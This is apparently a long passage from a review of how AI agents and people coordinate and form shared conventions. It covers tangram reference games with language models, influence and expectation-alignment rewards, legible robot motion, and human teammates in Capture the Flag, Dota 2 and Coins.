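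Models from different companies can have similar trouble with each other. When Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy ranged from 8% to 63% depending on the round and which model was describing. They ran each pairing only once or twice, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the drop resembles the one seen in cross-play.

Changing the training reward may work better than giving instructions. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), models trained only to be understood kept repeating long messages. Models that were also penalized for each message reused words from earlier turns and dropped unnecessary detail. According to Jones and colleagues, these models also formed conventions with human listeners. But the model always wrote the descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could learn a person's code.

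### Learning a code and helping to make one

A code is stable if partners keep using it in the same way and it keeps working. Two copies of GPT-5 had a stable code for the tangrams, and researchers could establish this without testing any other partners. Partners with a stable code may still understand its symbols differently. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) points out that most studies of invented communication don't check for this if the agents coordinate.

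Whether people can learn a machine's code is a separate question that researchers must test with human players. The prototypes are modest evidence that people can. But people have no say in a fixed code, so testing whether they can help shape one requires a partner that also adapts.

In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) gave people and the language model Llama 3 nonsense words, such as "watopo", for 27 pictures that differed in shape, colour and number of items. Players learned the words for 15 of the pictures, then took turns naming a picture for a partner, who chose from four options. Players could change the words as they played.

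Fifteen human pairs improved from 52% correct in the first round to 80% in the fourth. Fifteen people paired with Llama averaged 66%, above the 25% expected from guessing but below both the human pairs and the pairs of Llama copies. Llama copies playing together tended to make words longer and reuse the same word for several pictures, while human pairs kept words shorter and more distinct. The mixed pairs' vocabularies mostly followed the human pattern.

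This looks like a code that people helped to shape, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues think Llama was the more flexible partner. The task also avoided a difficulty that GPT-5 faced with the tangrams. Llama received each picture as a written list of shape, colour and number, so the partners couldn't disagree about whether a picture showed a skater or a set of triangles.

### When agents join a group

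With more than two players, the code also depends on how many of them are machines. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) formed groups of 24 and showed everyone the same tangram for 40 rounds. Each round, the program paired players at random. Both partners described the tangram in one sentence, then saw each other's sentence and earned more the closer the two were in meaning. The agents were copies of the language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Players knew that a partner might be an AI but not how many agents were in the group.

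The researchers measured consensus by how similar the descriptions were in the final round, with 1 meaning identical.

| Share of agents | People | Agents | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0 | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | about 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | about 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 |

Chen and colleagues explain the fall and recovery by who adapted to whom. The agents' first descriptions were already similar, and agents changed their descriptions less during the game than people did. Three agents among 21 people seemed to move towards the human descriptions, although the difference wasn't significant with so few agents. In the groups with 8 or 12 agents, people moved towards the agents' descriptions more than agents moved towards theirs, but not enough for everyone to agree. With 18 agents, the six people largely adopted the agents' way of describing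 the figure.

To trace whose expressions shaped the result, the researchers looked at who used each lasting word most in the first few rounds after it appeared. They did the same for ideas, which they identified as clusters of related descriptions. They adjusted for the numbers of people and agents, so a score of 50% means that neither side had more than its share of influence. When agents made up a third of the group, their score was 60.7% for words but works out at about 36% for ideas. People picked up the agents' vocabulary but still largely determined what the figure was supposed to be. When agents made up 75% of the group, their score for ideas reached 100%.

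The lasting vocabulary of a group of three agents included "rabbit" and "sit", while that of a group of 18 was mostly geometric, with words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Agents within each group agreed strongly, but a newcomer would probably find "rabbit" easier to remember than the geometric words.

Changing the agents' instructions shifted this balance. When the researchers told the agents in a group that was one-third agents to stick to their own wording, consensus fell by a further 9.6%, but the agents' influence over ideas grew relative to their influence over words. Telling them to copy their partners reduced that relative influence without significantly changing consensus. With a smaller Qwen model that was less consistent from round to round, consensus rose to 0.725. The share of agents at which they disrupt a group therefore depends on the model.

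The main weakness is that each condition had only one group. Players in a group influence one another, so one early description that catches on could affect all 24, and the statistical tests can't rule out such accidents. The fall at one-third is the best supported part of the pattern, because the two groups with altered instructions also had low consensus. The rise with three agents and the recovery with 18 were each seen in only one group. Every group also described the same figure.

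In a questionnaire afterwards, people were generally less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, but more willing if it was similar to the one the rest of the group was using. This reluctance disappeared in the group with 18 agents, but its six human members agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three agents did with theirs.

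## Influence and expectation rewards among machines

Agents that each pursue their own reward often fail to develop a useful code for communicating, even when they can send messages. An intrinsic reward can encourage habits that communication depends on. Researchers have rewarded agents for changing what their partners do, and for acting in ways that their partners would predict. Both rewards might also help a human partner, but these experiments tested them only with other agents.

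### Rewarding influence

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) added a weighted influence reward to the task reward. In their games, each agent earns its own task reward, so an agent can increase its reward in ways that reduce another's.

To calculate the influence reward, the program takes the probabilities of a partner's possible next actions, given what the agent has just done. It also works out the partner's probabilities after every action the agent might have taken, and averages them, with more weight on the actions the agent was more likely to take. The reward is the divergence between the two:

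influence reward = Σ p(b | a) × ln[p(b | a) / p(b)]

Here a is the agent's action, p(b | a) is the probability that the partner then chooses action b, p(b) is the average probability of b, and the sum runs over all the partner's possible actions. With several partners, the program adds up the divergences.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to step forward or stay still. If it steps forward, its partner goes right with probability 0.9, and if it stays still, the partner goes right with probability 0.1. On average, the partner goes right half the time. When the agent steps forward, it earns

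0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Staying still also earns 0.37 nats, because it shifts the partner's behavior just as far the other way. The reward would be zero if the partner ignored the agent, and about 0.69 if the agent's action completely determined the partner's.

An agent has to vary its behaviour to earn much. If this agent stepped forward 90% of the time, its partner would go right with an average probability of 0.82. Stepping forward would then earn about 0.025 and staying still about 1.24, for an average of only 0.15. An agent that always stepped forward would earn nothing. Over many rounds, the average reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how well one action predicts the other, so the reward favours actions that work as signals.

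The calculation ignores whether the partner benefits. Going right might lead the partner to food or into a dead end, and the agent would earn 0.37 either way. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the same point about the reward. In Overcooked, for example, a cook who blocks a corridor changes what the other cook does. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative and that the result may depend on the task and the balance between the two rewards.

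### Apples, a river and a box

Jaques and colleagues used two games in which five agents earn a point for each apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so a group that picks too greedily runs out. An agent can also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. In both games, each agent does best in the short term by letting others do the cleaning or hold back from picking.

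The researchers tried three versions of the reward. In the first, the program read the partners' probabilities directly from their networks, and only some of the agents earned the reward. In the second, agents sent symbols and earned the reward when a symbol changed another agent's next action. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others' actions by watching them and used those predictions to estimate its own influence. The table shows the group's total reward at the end of training.

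| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 89 | 485 |
| Penalty for unequal rewards, from earlier work | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated from predictions | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat the task reward alone, but none was best in both games. The first version also outscored agents that received information about one another's actions but no influence reward. This is a fairer comparison, so the reward itself seems to have helped.

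The best runs of the first version measured influence with formulas other than the one above, although the researchers report that the choice made little difference. In Cleanup, the best setting also rewarded the agent that responded to the influence. In Harvest, the researchers left out runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because the others can score very well with one fewer competitor. The influence agents still scored higher when the score also counted how evenly the agents shared the reward. This matters for a person joining the group, who could get no apples even if the group's total were high.

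A simpler test shows the reward working as intended. One agent starts trapped in a box, and another can either let it out or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. The free agent never opened the box with the task reward alone, but with the influence reward it did so in 88% of rounds, usually within the first few steps. Releasing a trapped agent greatly changes what it can do, so the influential action also helped the other agent. The researchers designed the test this way to check the reward, and it doesn't show what agents would do if the most influential action were harmful.

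### A signal made of movement

In one high-scoring Cleanup run, only one agent earned the influence reward. The other agents wandered about while they waited for apples, but this one moved only to pursue an apple. A nearby agent that saw it move could infer that there was an apple outside its own view. If it didn't head for the apple patch, an agent that had been cleaning the river could tell that no apples had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the dance that bees use to communicate, and saw a similar effect in Harvest.

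To read this signal, a person would have to know that the agent can see apples that they can't and that, unlike the others, it moves only when it has found one. They would also need to have the agent on their screen. Its training partners received information about its actions even when it was out of view, and before choosing their own.

People could probably learn what the movement means. A player who follows the agent and finds apples has a good reason to follow it again. Stillness is harder to interpret, because the agent might be waiting, or it might be stuck, as self-play agents in Overcooked often were. Following the agent also might not help the player, since the agent is on its way to collect the apple itself. These are guesses about people. It is also unclear how often the reward produces such a signal, because the researchers found it by watching selected runs.

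Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages should be less risky because the listener can ignore them. A listener's movements earn only the task reward, so it has no reason to respond to a message unless the message helps it. Across 100 training set-ups, agents whose actions depended more on messages tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because a set-up that helps agents learn could raise both influence and reward. Listeners were also selective, with influence rising above its average in fewer than 10% of time steps.

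A person who has just joined the group hasn't had thousands of rounds to learn which symbols to ignore, so they might act on a meaningless symbol or overlook a useful one. Jaques and colleagues also point out that a speaker loses influence by sending unreliable messages only if the same partners keep meeting, so their result may not extend to a single encounter.

The version that relies on predictions would be the easiest to use with people, because it needs only a record of what a partner does. However, an agent that had learned to predict other agents could badly misjudge its influence on a person. The agent also earns the reward only when its partner is in view, which may encourage it to stay close, and in a narrow kitchen it could get in the person's way.

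Researchers later tried a different influence reward with people in Overcooked, but the agents in these experiments played only with one another.

### Rewarding agents for matching forecasts

An agent might also be easier to work with if its partners could predict what would happen next. *ELIGN* (short for expectation alignment; Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rewards an agent when its neighbours' predictions about it come true. The idea comes from animal groups such as locust swarms, whose members coordinate by responding to those nearby.

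Each agent learns a forecasting model, f, which takes an agent's current observation o and its action a, and predicts what that agent will observe next. If o′ is what it actually observes, the reward is

expectation reward = −(1/n) × Σ ‖o′ − fⱼ(o, a)‖

where fⱼ is neighbour j's model, n is the number of neighbours in view, counting the agent itself, and the double bars measure the distance between the forecast and the outcome. If one forecast is exactly right and another is off by 0.2, the agent earns −0.1. The best possible reward is zero, for forecasts that are all correct.

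Agents that train separately cannot access one another's models, so each agent uses its own model in place of its neighbour's and limits the forecast to what both can see. Ma and colleagues also tested a simpler variant, self-alignment, in which an agent tries to match only its own forecasts.

One of their tests was cooperative navigation, in which a team has to occupy several goals at once and each agent sees only part of the map. The table gives average scores and standard errors. The last row shows the opposite of expectation alignment, a curiosity reward that agents receive for outcomes that differ from the forecasts.

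| Extra reward | Three agents | Five agents | Five agents, partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 139.07 ± 13.63 | 459.92 ± 22.44 | 434.68 ± 6.42 |
| Matching own forecasts | 155.88 ± 5.11 | 498.24 ± 9.77 | 471.07 ± 5.00 |
| Matching neighbours' forecasts | 141.04 ± 8.04 | 488.83 ± 20.82 | 511.97 ± 6.95 |
| Defying neighbours' forecasts | 125.42 ± 11.95 | 497.15 ± 11.47 | – |

With three agents, self-alignment scored about 17 points more than the task reward alone. The standard error of that difference is about 15 points, so five training runs per method aren't enough to show that the improvement is real. The variant that takes neighbours into account barely improved the score. With five agents, rewarding surprises worked about as well as rewarding correct forecasts, so it's hard to attribute the gain to predictability.

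Ma and colleagues also started all three agents in the centre of the map, at the same distance from every goal. This comes closer to testing a convention, because distance no longer determines which agent should go to which goal. The researchers observed that agents with the expectation reward split up, while agents without it headed for the same goal. Average scores differed only slightly, at 110.29 ± 9.67 for self-alignment and 97.45 ± 10.49 for the task reward alone. The variant based on neighbours' forecasts scored 92.41 ± 10.70.

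The reward looks more useful with unfamiliar partners. In the five-agent game, agents rewarded for matching their neighbours' forecasts scored 77 points more with partners from other runs than agents without the reward. But those partners had trained with the same reward, in runs that differed only in their seeds. The game is also a weak test for clashing conventions, because agents without the extra reward lost only about 5% of their score when their partners changed, whereas self-play agents in Hanabi lost almost 90%.

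### From a machine's forecast to a person's expectations

The expectation reward favours actions whose consequences are easy to forecast, because the forecasting model receives the agent's action before it makes its prediction. Suppose everyone expects an agent to go to the nearest goal, and it turns away instead. If the model correctly predicts where the turn will take the agent, the agent loses no reward for making a surprising choice. The actions the reward favours may often be the ones a partner would expect, since a model is likely to be most accurate about situations that have come up many times, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

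A second problem is that each agent uses its own model in place of its neighbour's, which is reasonable when the two have the same body and similar training. In a version of the navigation game, half the agents were large and slow and half were small and fast. With four agents, matching neighbours' forecasts gave the best score of any method, 311.67 compared with 284.42 for the task reward alone. With six, both expectation variants scored below 650, while both curiosity rewards scored about 700. Ma and colleagues suspect that agents of different sizes and speeds are harder to predict, and that poor forecasts make the reward misleading. In another test, performance tended to fall as they added random errors to the forecasts.

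People differ from trained agents partly because they pause, change their minds and bring habits from other games. An agent could match its own forecasts perfectly and still keep surprising a human partner. To reward it for meeting human expectations, researchers would need to know what people expect, either by asking them to predict its next move or by learning from records of such predictions. Ma and colleagues did neither, and they say they haven't tested how the reward affects human collaborators.

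### Predictable and legible movement

An agent can act predictably without making its intentions clear. Ma and colleagues warn that "predictability does not imply legibility", a distinction that comes from research on robots. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) call a movement predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly and confidently infer it.

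Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the example of a robot reaching for one of two objects that are close together. The predictable movement is to reach straight for the object, but at first the robot could be reaching for either one. Swinging the hand out to the side, away from the other object, is less predictable but more legible, because an observer can tell sooner which object the robot is reaching for.

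Bayes' rule explains why. The probability of a goal, given the movement so far, is proportional to

P(movement so far | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose the two objects are equally likely goals, and an observer expects the hand to start straight ahead with probability 0.7 for either one. The observer also expects a swing to the right with probability 0.2 if the goal is the right-hand object, but only 0.02 if it is the left-hand one. A straight start leaves the odds at 50–50. After a swing to the right, the probability that the goal is the right-hand object is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.02), or about 91%. The observer therefore learns far more about the goal from the swing, even though it was much less likely than a straight start.

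These researchers start with a model of human observers instead of other robots' forecasts. They assume that people expect efficient movement, such as a short path to the goal, but acknowledge that it is hard to learn what each observer considers efficient. Their tests of the model on people, using a simulated dot, a two-armed robot and a human actor, confirm that predictability and legibility can conflict.

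In Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), exaggerating a robot's path to make it more legible helped novices recognise its goal, but too much exaggeration confused them and made them less confident about what the robot was doing. Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), reports results from a physical task that suggest predictable and legible movement can improve team performance and people's trust and comfort. These results are encouraging for the general idea, but the robots planned their movements using a model of people, so they aren't evidence that ELIGN's reward would have the same effect.

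A designer can also build legibility into reinforcement learning. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) describes an agent that loses reward for actions typical of agents with other aims. In a world of coloured cells, the method steers an agent away from colours that belong to other policies. This comes closer than ELIGN to showing an observer what the agent is trying to do. But the legibility score comes from the agent's model of an observer, so a higher score doesn't establish that people recognise the aim sooner.

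### What each reward predicts for a human partner

If the influence reward carries over to people, a person's choices should depend more on what the agent does. The team should score more when the agent knows something useful and the person can work out the signal, as might happen with the apples. With arbitrary symbols, any benefit should be small at first and grow as the person learns the code. If the agent influences the person by getting in the way, the person will change course more often and the team will score less. Measuring influence alone would not distinguish a helpful signal from an obstruction. In Hanabi, the learned agent whose moves were most closely linked to its partners' moves was not the one people liked best.

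If the expectation reward carries over to people, they should get better at predicting where the agent will be a moment later and collide with it less. They may need to watch it for a while first, because it learned habits that fit mach​ine forecasts. The reward gives no reason to expect people to recognise the agent's goal any sooner. Two goals might lie in the same direction, and the formula does not reward the agent for taking a detour that would show which one it has chosen.

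The two rewards can also favour opposite behaviour. In a quiet part of the map, an agent that never moves is very easy to predict, so it scores well on the expectation reward, but it earns nothing for influence because its behaviour never varies. A person would find such a partner of little use. The apple-seeking agent in Cleanup also stood still most of the time, but its partners could learn something when it moved.

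## Capture the Flag: agents with evolved internal rewards as human teammates

The agents trained with influence and expectation rewards played only with one another, whereas people joined the agents' teams in Capture the Flag, a mode of the video game *Quake III Arena*. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play this mode using rewards that evolved during training. The agents won more often than people did, and players rated them more collaborative than human teammates. But a good player can win matches for a teammate without coordinating with them, so these results don't by themselves show that people could use the agents' habits.

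### Thirteen events and two levels of learning

Two teams, usually of two players, each try to take the flag from the other team's base and carry it back to their own. A capture counts only if the team's own flag is at its base. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their own base. The team with the most captures after five minutes wins. Each match takes place on a randomly generated map. The agents see only a first-person view of it and cannot send messages.

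An agent takes about 4,500 actions in a match, and it is hard to tell from the result which ones helped. Agents that learned from wins and losses alone made no progress. The game also awards points during the match, such as 1 for picking up the opponents' flag and 6 for capturing it, but these values may not be the best for learning to win.

Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own weights for 13 events. During play, the agent learns to maximise

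E[Σ γᵗ w(eₜ)]

where eₜ is the event at time t, w(eₜ) is the weight that the agent's internal reward gives it, and γ is the discount factor. The weights start at random sizes, positive for events such as capturing a flag and negative for events such as being tagged.

Selection then changes the reward weights. A population of 30 agents trains together, each playing with and against others, usually of similar skill. At intervals, the program compares two agents' estimated chances of winning. If one is clearly weaker, it copies the other's network, reward weights and training settings, and the program may raise or lower each copied reward weight or setting by 20%. An agent whose reward weights favour picking up the flag but give almost nothing for carrying it home may earn plenty of internal reward and still lose matches, so its reward weights are unlikely to spread.

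The internal reward is therefore a learned proxy for winning. It replaces the task reward during play, whereas the intrinsic rewards described earlier add to it. Winning matters only when the program selects agents. Three of the 13 events are a teammate capturing, picking up or returning a flag, so an agent can earn reward from a teammate's success, and it earns the same amount whether or not it helped.

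The weights changed over about 450,000 matches. The weight on picking up the opponents' flag was large early on and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent's capture both doubled.

### Forty people in mixed teams

Jaderberg and colleagues recruited 40 people with experience in first-person games and split them into five groups of eight. After two practice matches against scripted bots, each person played seven matches in which the program randomly assigned people and agents as teammates and opponents. Players didn't know who was an agent and couldn't communicate.

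In matches between two people and two agents, the people captured 16 fewer flags on average. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won 5% of the time. Jaderberg and colleagues took this as a sign that the agents could cooperate with teammates they had never encountered. According to PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games*, mixed teams also captured more flags on average than pairs of people.

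In *Capture the Flag*, a later account published when the research appeared in *Science*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) reported that surveyed participants rated the agents more collaborative than human players. They gave neither the survey question nor the ratings. PBS added that most of the teammates people preferred were machines. Players didn't know which teammates were machines, so their opinions of AI are unlikely to explain these results. They may have favored the agents because they liked being on the winning side. Siu and colleagues found only a weak link between people's ratings and their scores in Hanabi, but the difference in skill between people and agents was much larger in Capture the Flag.

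In a separate test, two professional games testers, who could talk freely to each other, played as a team against a fixed pair of agents. After six hours on a single complicated map, they could win consistently. They studied the agents' preferred routes, drew maps and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. When the map changed every match, they won only 25% of matches and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice.

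The testers' success on the fixed map shows that people can learn an agent's habits by watching it. A human teammate could presumably learn the same routes and use them to divide up the map. But the testers needed hours of deliberate study, while tournament players had only seven short matches with changing partners.

### Which habits a person could use

To find out what the agents had learned, Jaderberg and colleagues divided play into two-second segments and had a program sort these into 32 kinds of behaviour. Some were familiar human tactics, such as waiting at the opponents' base for their flag to reappear, which agents learned early in training. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common towards the end. The researchers think following declined because agents learned to take complementary roles.

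An agent waiting at the opponents' base can help a human teammate who doesn't know it is there. When the person captures a flag, it reappears where the agent is standing, and the agent can take it straight away. A *New York Times* report archived by News Sniffer describes a related behavior, in which agents raced to the opponents' base when a teammate was about to capture a flag. Here the agent responds to what its teammate is doing, but the person still doesn't have to play any differently.

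These tactics work because of the rules of the game, so an experienced player should recognise them, whereas a private code in Hanabi is arbitrary. Which player defends the base is closer to a convention, because a team can often do equally well with either player defending. If both defend, nobody fetches the flag, and a person who can't see the agent may not realise that it is defending too.

The agents also exploited a bug that gave a speed boost when they shot a teammate in the back, according to Smithsonian Magazine. An agent that had trained with others could treat the shot as help, but it would probably have confused a human teammate, who could reasonably take it for a mistake or an attack.

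The agents' mix of behaviours was most like that of people after about 200,000 matches, less than halfway through training and roughly when the agents overtook strong human players. With more training, the agents won more often but their behaviour became less human, and people didn't necessarily share the habits they added. Jaderberg and colleagues didn't test whether people played better with the earlier agents, so the effect of this change on human teammates is unknown.

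### A better player or a better teammate

An agent that tags every opponent it meets and captures a flag each minute will win most matches with its teammate even if the two never coordinate. The agents had some advantages over people in individual skill. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after an average of 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and hit with 80% of their attempts, compared with 48%. People had sharper vision and finer controls, and were better at tagging opponents from a distance.

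Jaderberg and colleagues tested these advantages by making some of the agents' successful tags fail. When tagging accuracy fell from 80% to 40%, below the human level, the agents' win rate against scripted bots fell only from 100% to 90%. In 2019, they also described agents trained with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, comparable to the reaction times of people who play video games. Strong human players won 21% of matches against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did but captured, picked up and recovered more flags.

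Fast reactions and accurate tagging therefore don't explain most of the agents' success, though other individual skills could. For example, the agents had practised for the equivalent of more than four years of continuous play and may have been better at finding their way around unfamiliar maps. The win rates with the delay also come from people playing against agents, so they don't measure how well an agent worked with a human teammate.

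Another test had no opponents. Two copies of an agent had to collect flags on new maps. The researchers call this task "fetch" and use it to measure cooperation while navigating. The table gives the average number of flags collected per match by agents trained on the full game.

| Training | Rewards for events | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | set by hand | 9 |
| Population | set by hand | 14 |
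| Population | evolved | 23 |
| Population, with a network that works at two speeds | evolved | 37 |

Comparing the second and third rows is the fairest test of the evolved rewards, because both kinds of agent used the same kind of network and trained in a population. The improvement from 14 flags to 23 suggests that the new rewards helped with something other than fighting. But agents that navigate better would collect more flags even if they ignored each other. Testing one agent alone would have shown how much the second one added. The partners were also copies of each other, so the result is weak evidence of how well the agents would play with people.

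The way the researchers rated players makes it harder still to separate skill from coordination. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess, and assumed that a team's rating R is the sum of its players' ratings:

P(blue beats red) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_red − R_blue)/400))

The formula has no term for how well teammates work together, and it can account for the mixed teams' victories without any cooperation. If a person and an agent beat two agents 5% of the time, the person's rating must be about 510 points below an agent's. Two such people would then be about 1,020 points behind two agents and win roughly once in 360 matches, so pairs of people could easily win no matches in a small tournament. If mixed teams won more often than the players' separate ratings imply, that would be evidence of good coordination, while winning less often would be evidence of clashing habits.

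Other experiments also show that one player's skill can improve a joint result. McDonald and Gonzalez had people play a volleyball video game against a trained agent or another person. Rallies lasted longer against the agent because it reliably returned the ball, even though the players were opponents with no reason to cooperate.

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the same possibility in a cooperative game. A person and an agent chased moving targets, each of which disappeared when either player reached it. The agents followed written rules instead of learning by reinforcement. One agent ignored the person, and the other four accommodated the person in different ways, such as by keeping a distance or leaving certain targets alone.

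The agent that ignored its partner scored highest of any agent, while people scored lowest with it. When there were at most five targets at a time, its teams also had the highest combined score. It often took targets that the person was already chasing, but collected enough points to make up for this. With up to 15 targets, teams with one of the more considerate agents did about as well or slightly better.

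People still disliked the agent that ignored them. When they chose between it and another agent, they picked it only 20% of the time when there were few targets and 23% when there were many. They tended to prefer agents that left the two players with more equal scores. This is some reason to take the Capture the Flag survey seriously, since people don't automatically like a skilled but inconsiderate partner. However, the Capture the Flag agents were rated against human players, and a strong teammate in that game may get in the way less than one competing for the same few targets.

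### OpenAI Five with human teammates

OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 mainly by playing against itself, also joined teams with people. Dota 2 has five players on each side, each controlling a character called a hero. During training, copies of the same network controlled all five. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how these copies shared rewards through a setting called team spirit:

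rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is what hero i earns, ρ̄ is the team average, and τ is team spirit. If one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing, the average is 2. With τ at 0.3, the first hero receives 7.6 and each of the others receives 0.6. With τ at 1, all five receive 2.

The developers raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. They wanted the heroes to eventually play for the team, but found that a low value at first made it clearer which hero's actions had earned a reward. Team spirit encourages a hero to give up its own reward for a larger team reward, but not to learn habits that a person would recognise, since its teammates in training were always copies of the same agent.

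Some of the resulting habits differed from people's. Human players usually keep each hero in one area of the map, while OpenAI Five moved heroes between areas much more often, so a person who expected a teammate to stay nearby could end up alone.

After OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019, it played an exhibition match with two people and three agents on each side. OpenAI (2019) called the system's ability to play with people "rudimentary" but was surprised by how well it worked without special training. Testers reported feeling supported by the agents and learning from them. Sheever, one of the players, recalled that an agent's hero had died trying to help her, as if it trusted her to know what she was doing, when she didn't. An agent's habit can thus be pleasant for a person without being useful. Backing up a teammate's attack makes sense if the teammate is a skilled copy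 of the agent, but it can waste a hero if the teammate has made a mistake.

The match can't show how much the agents helped, because each side had three of them and one side had to win. There were no all-human teams for comparison, and the players knew which teammates were machines. Many more people tried the cooperative mode when OpenAI opened the system to the public for a few days. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* gives the number as 18,689. Berner and colleagues report a 99.4% win rate from that event, but it comes from the competitive games, in which OpenAI Five had no human teammates.

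## Coins: agents rewarded for caring about a partner's score

Teammates in Capture the Flag and Dota 2 win or lose together. In Coins, players have separate scores and can raise their own in ways that lower the other's, so a skilled agent can be bad for the person playing with it. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) trained some agents with rewards for their partner's score as well as their own, then asked people which agents they preferred to play with.

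### Why taking coins is tempting

Two players of different colours move around a small room where coins in the same two colours appear at random. A player collects a coin by stepping on it. Under the original rules, a player gets 1 point for every coin they collect, but if the coin is in their partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points.

| Coin collected | Original payoffs: collector | Original payoffs: partner | Raised payoffs: collector | Raised payoffs: partner |
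|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector's own colour | +1 | 0 | +3 | +2 |
| Partner's colour | +1 | −2 | +3 | 0 |

The games with people lasted a minute, and at the rate the researchers set, about 18 coins would appear, nine of each colour. With the original payoffs, two players who each collect all the coins of their own colour get 9 points apiece. If one of them also takes half of the other's coins, that player's score rises to 13.5 and the other's falls to −4.5. If both take half of each other's coins, both end up with 0. Coins is a social dilemma because each player scores higher by taking the partner's coins, whatever the partner does, but both score lower if they both do this than if neither does.

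The game requires little coordination. Players can block each other's way or race for the same coin, but they never have to hand anything over or act at a particular moment.

### Concern for others as an angle

Psychologists call a person's preferences about how to divide resources between themselves and others their social value orientation. According to *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), some people want as much as possible for themselves, while others want the largest combined total, the most for other people or the biggest lead over them.

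McKee and colleagues represented this orientation as an angle, θ, and trained each agent to maximise

r_self × cos θ + r_partner × sin θ

where r_self is the agent's own task reward and r_partner is its partner's. At 0°, the agent is selfish and only its own points count. At 45°, it is prosocial and both players' points count equally. At 90°, only the partner's points count, and at a negative angle the agent gains when its partner loses.

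Under the original payoffs, a selfish agent that takes one coin in its partner's colour receives 1 × 1 + (−2) × 0 = 1. A prosocial agent receives 1 × 0.71 + (−2) × 0.71, or about −0.71, for the same move, so it does better to leave the coin alone. For a coin of its own colour, the selfish agent receives 1 and the prosocial agent receives 0.71. Taking the partner's coin lowers an agent's reward once θ exceeds about 27°.

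This is an intrinsic reward in the sense used so far. Dividing the formula by cos θ doesn't change which behaviour is best, and the result is the agent's task reward plus tan θ times its partner's. The weight β is therefore tan θ, which is 0 for the selfish agent and 1 for the prosocial one. The team spirit setting in OpenAI Five also mixed an agent's reward with that of others, but those agents were already teammates.

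McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, had used a different formula. Their program calculated an angle from the rewards that players actually received and penalised an agent for missing its target:

task reward − w × |target angle − actual angle|

where w is a weight. If two players earn the same amount, the actual angle is 45°, whether they earn 1 point each or 10. A prosocial agent is therefore penalised for getting ahead of its partner as well as for falling behind. In the later formula, a prosocial agent's reward depends only on the total, however unequal the split.

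The earlier experiments, which had no human players, also show that some concern for others may not be enough to produce cooperation. In a version of Cleanup, the game with the polluted river, groups of prosocial agents earned a combined reward of about 1, hardly better than the −10 of selfish groups. Groups of agents with θ at 90° earned 564, but a small share of the agents received most of it.

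### Four agents and 501 people

For Coins, McKee and colleagues trained selfish and prosocial agents through self-play. The selfish agents quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to avoid their partner's, so their combined score stayed around zero. The prosocial agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they avoided their partner's colour and their combined score was much higher.

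The researchers also varied the agents' skill. "Steady" agents played as they had learned to, while "trembling" agents had each move replaced by a random one with probability 0.5. Combining the two settings gave four agents.

The researchers expected the angle to affect how warm an agent seemed and the random moves to affect how competent it seemed. Warmth means seeming to have good intentions, and competence means seeming able to achieve one's aims. After a game, people used five-point scales to rate how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" their partner had been. The first two ratings formed a warmth score and the last two a competence score.

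In the first study, 101 people each played 12 games under the original payoffs, three with each of the four agents. They rated their partner after each game, and after every second game they said which of their last two partners they preferred. They earned 10 cents a point, and their average bonus was $7.43, or about 6 points a game across all agents. The paper doesn't give people's average score with each agent.

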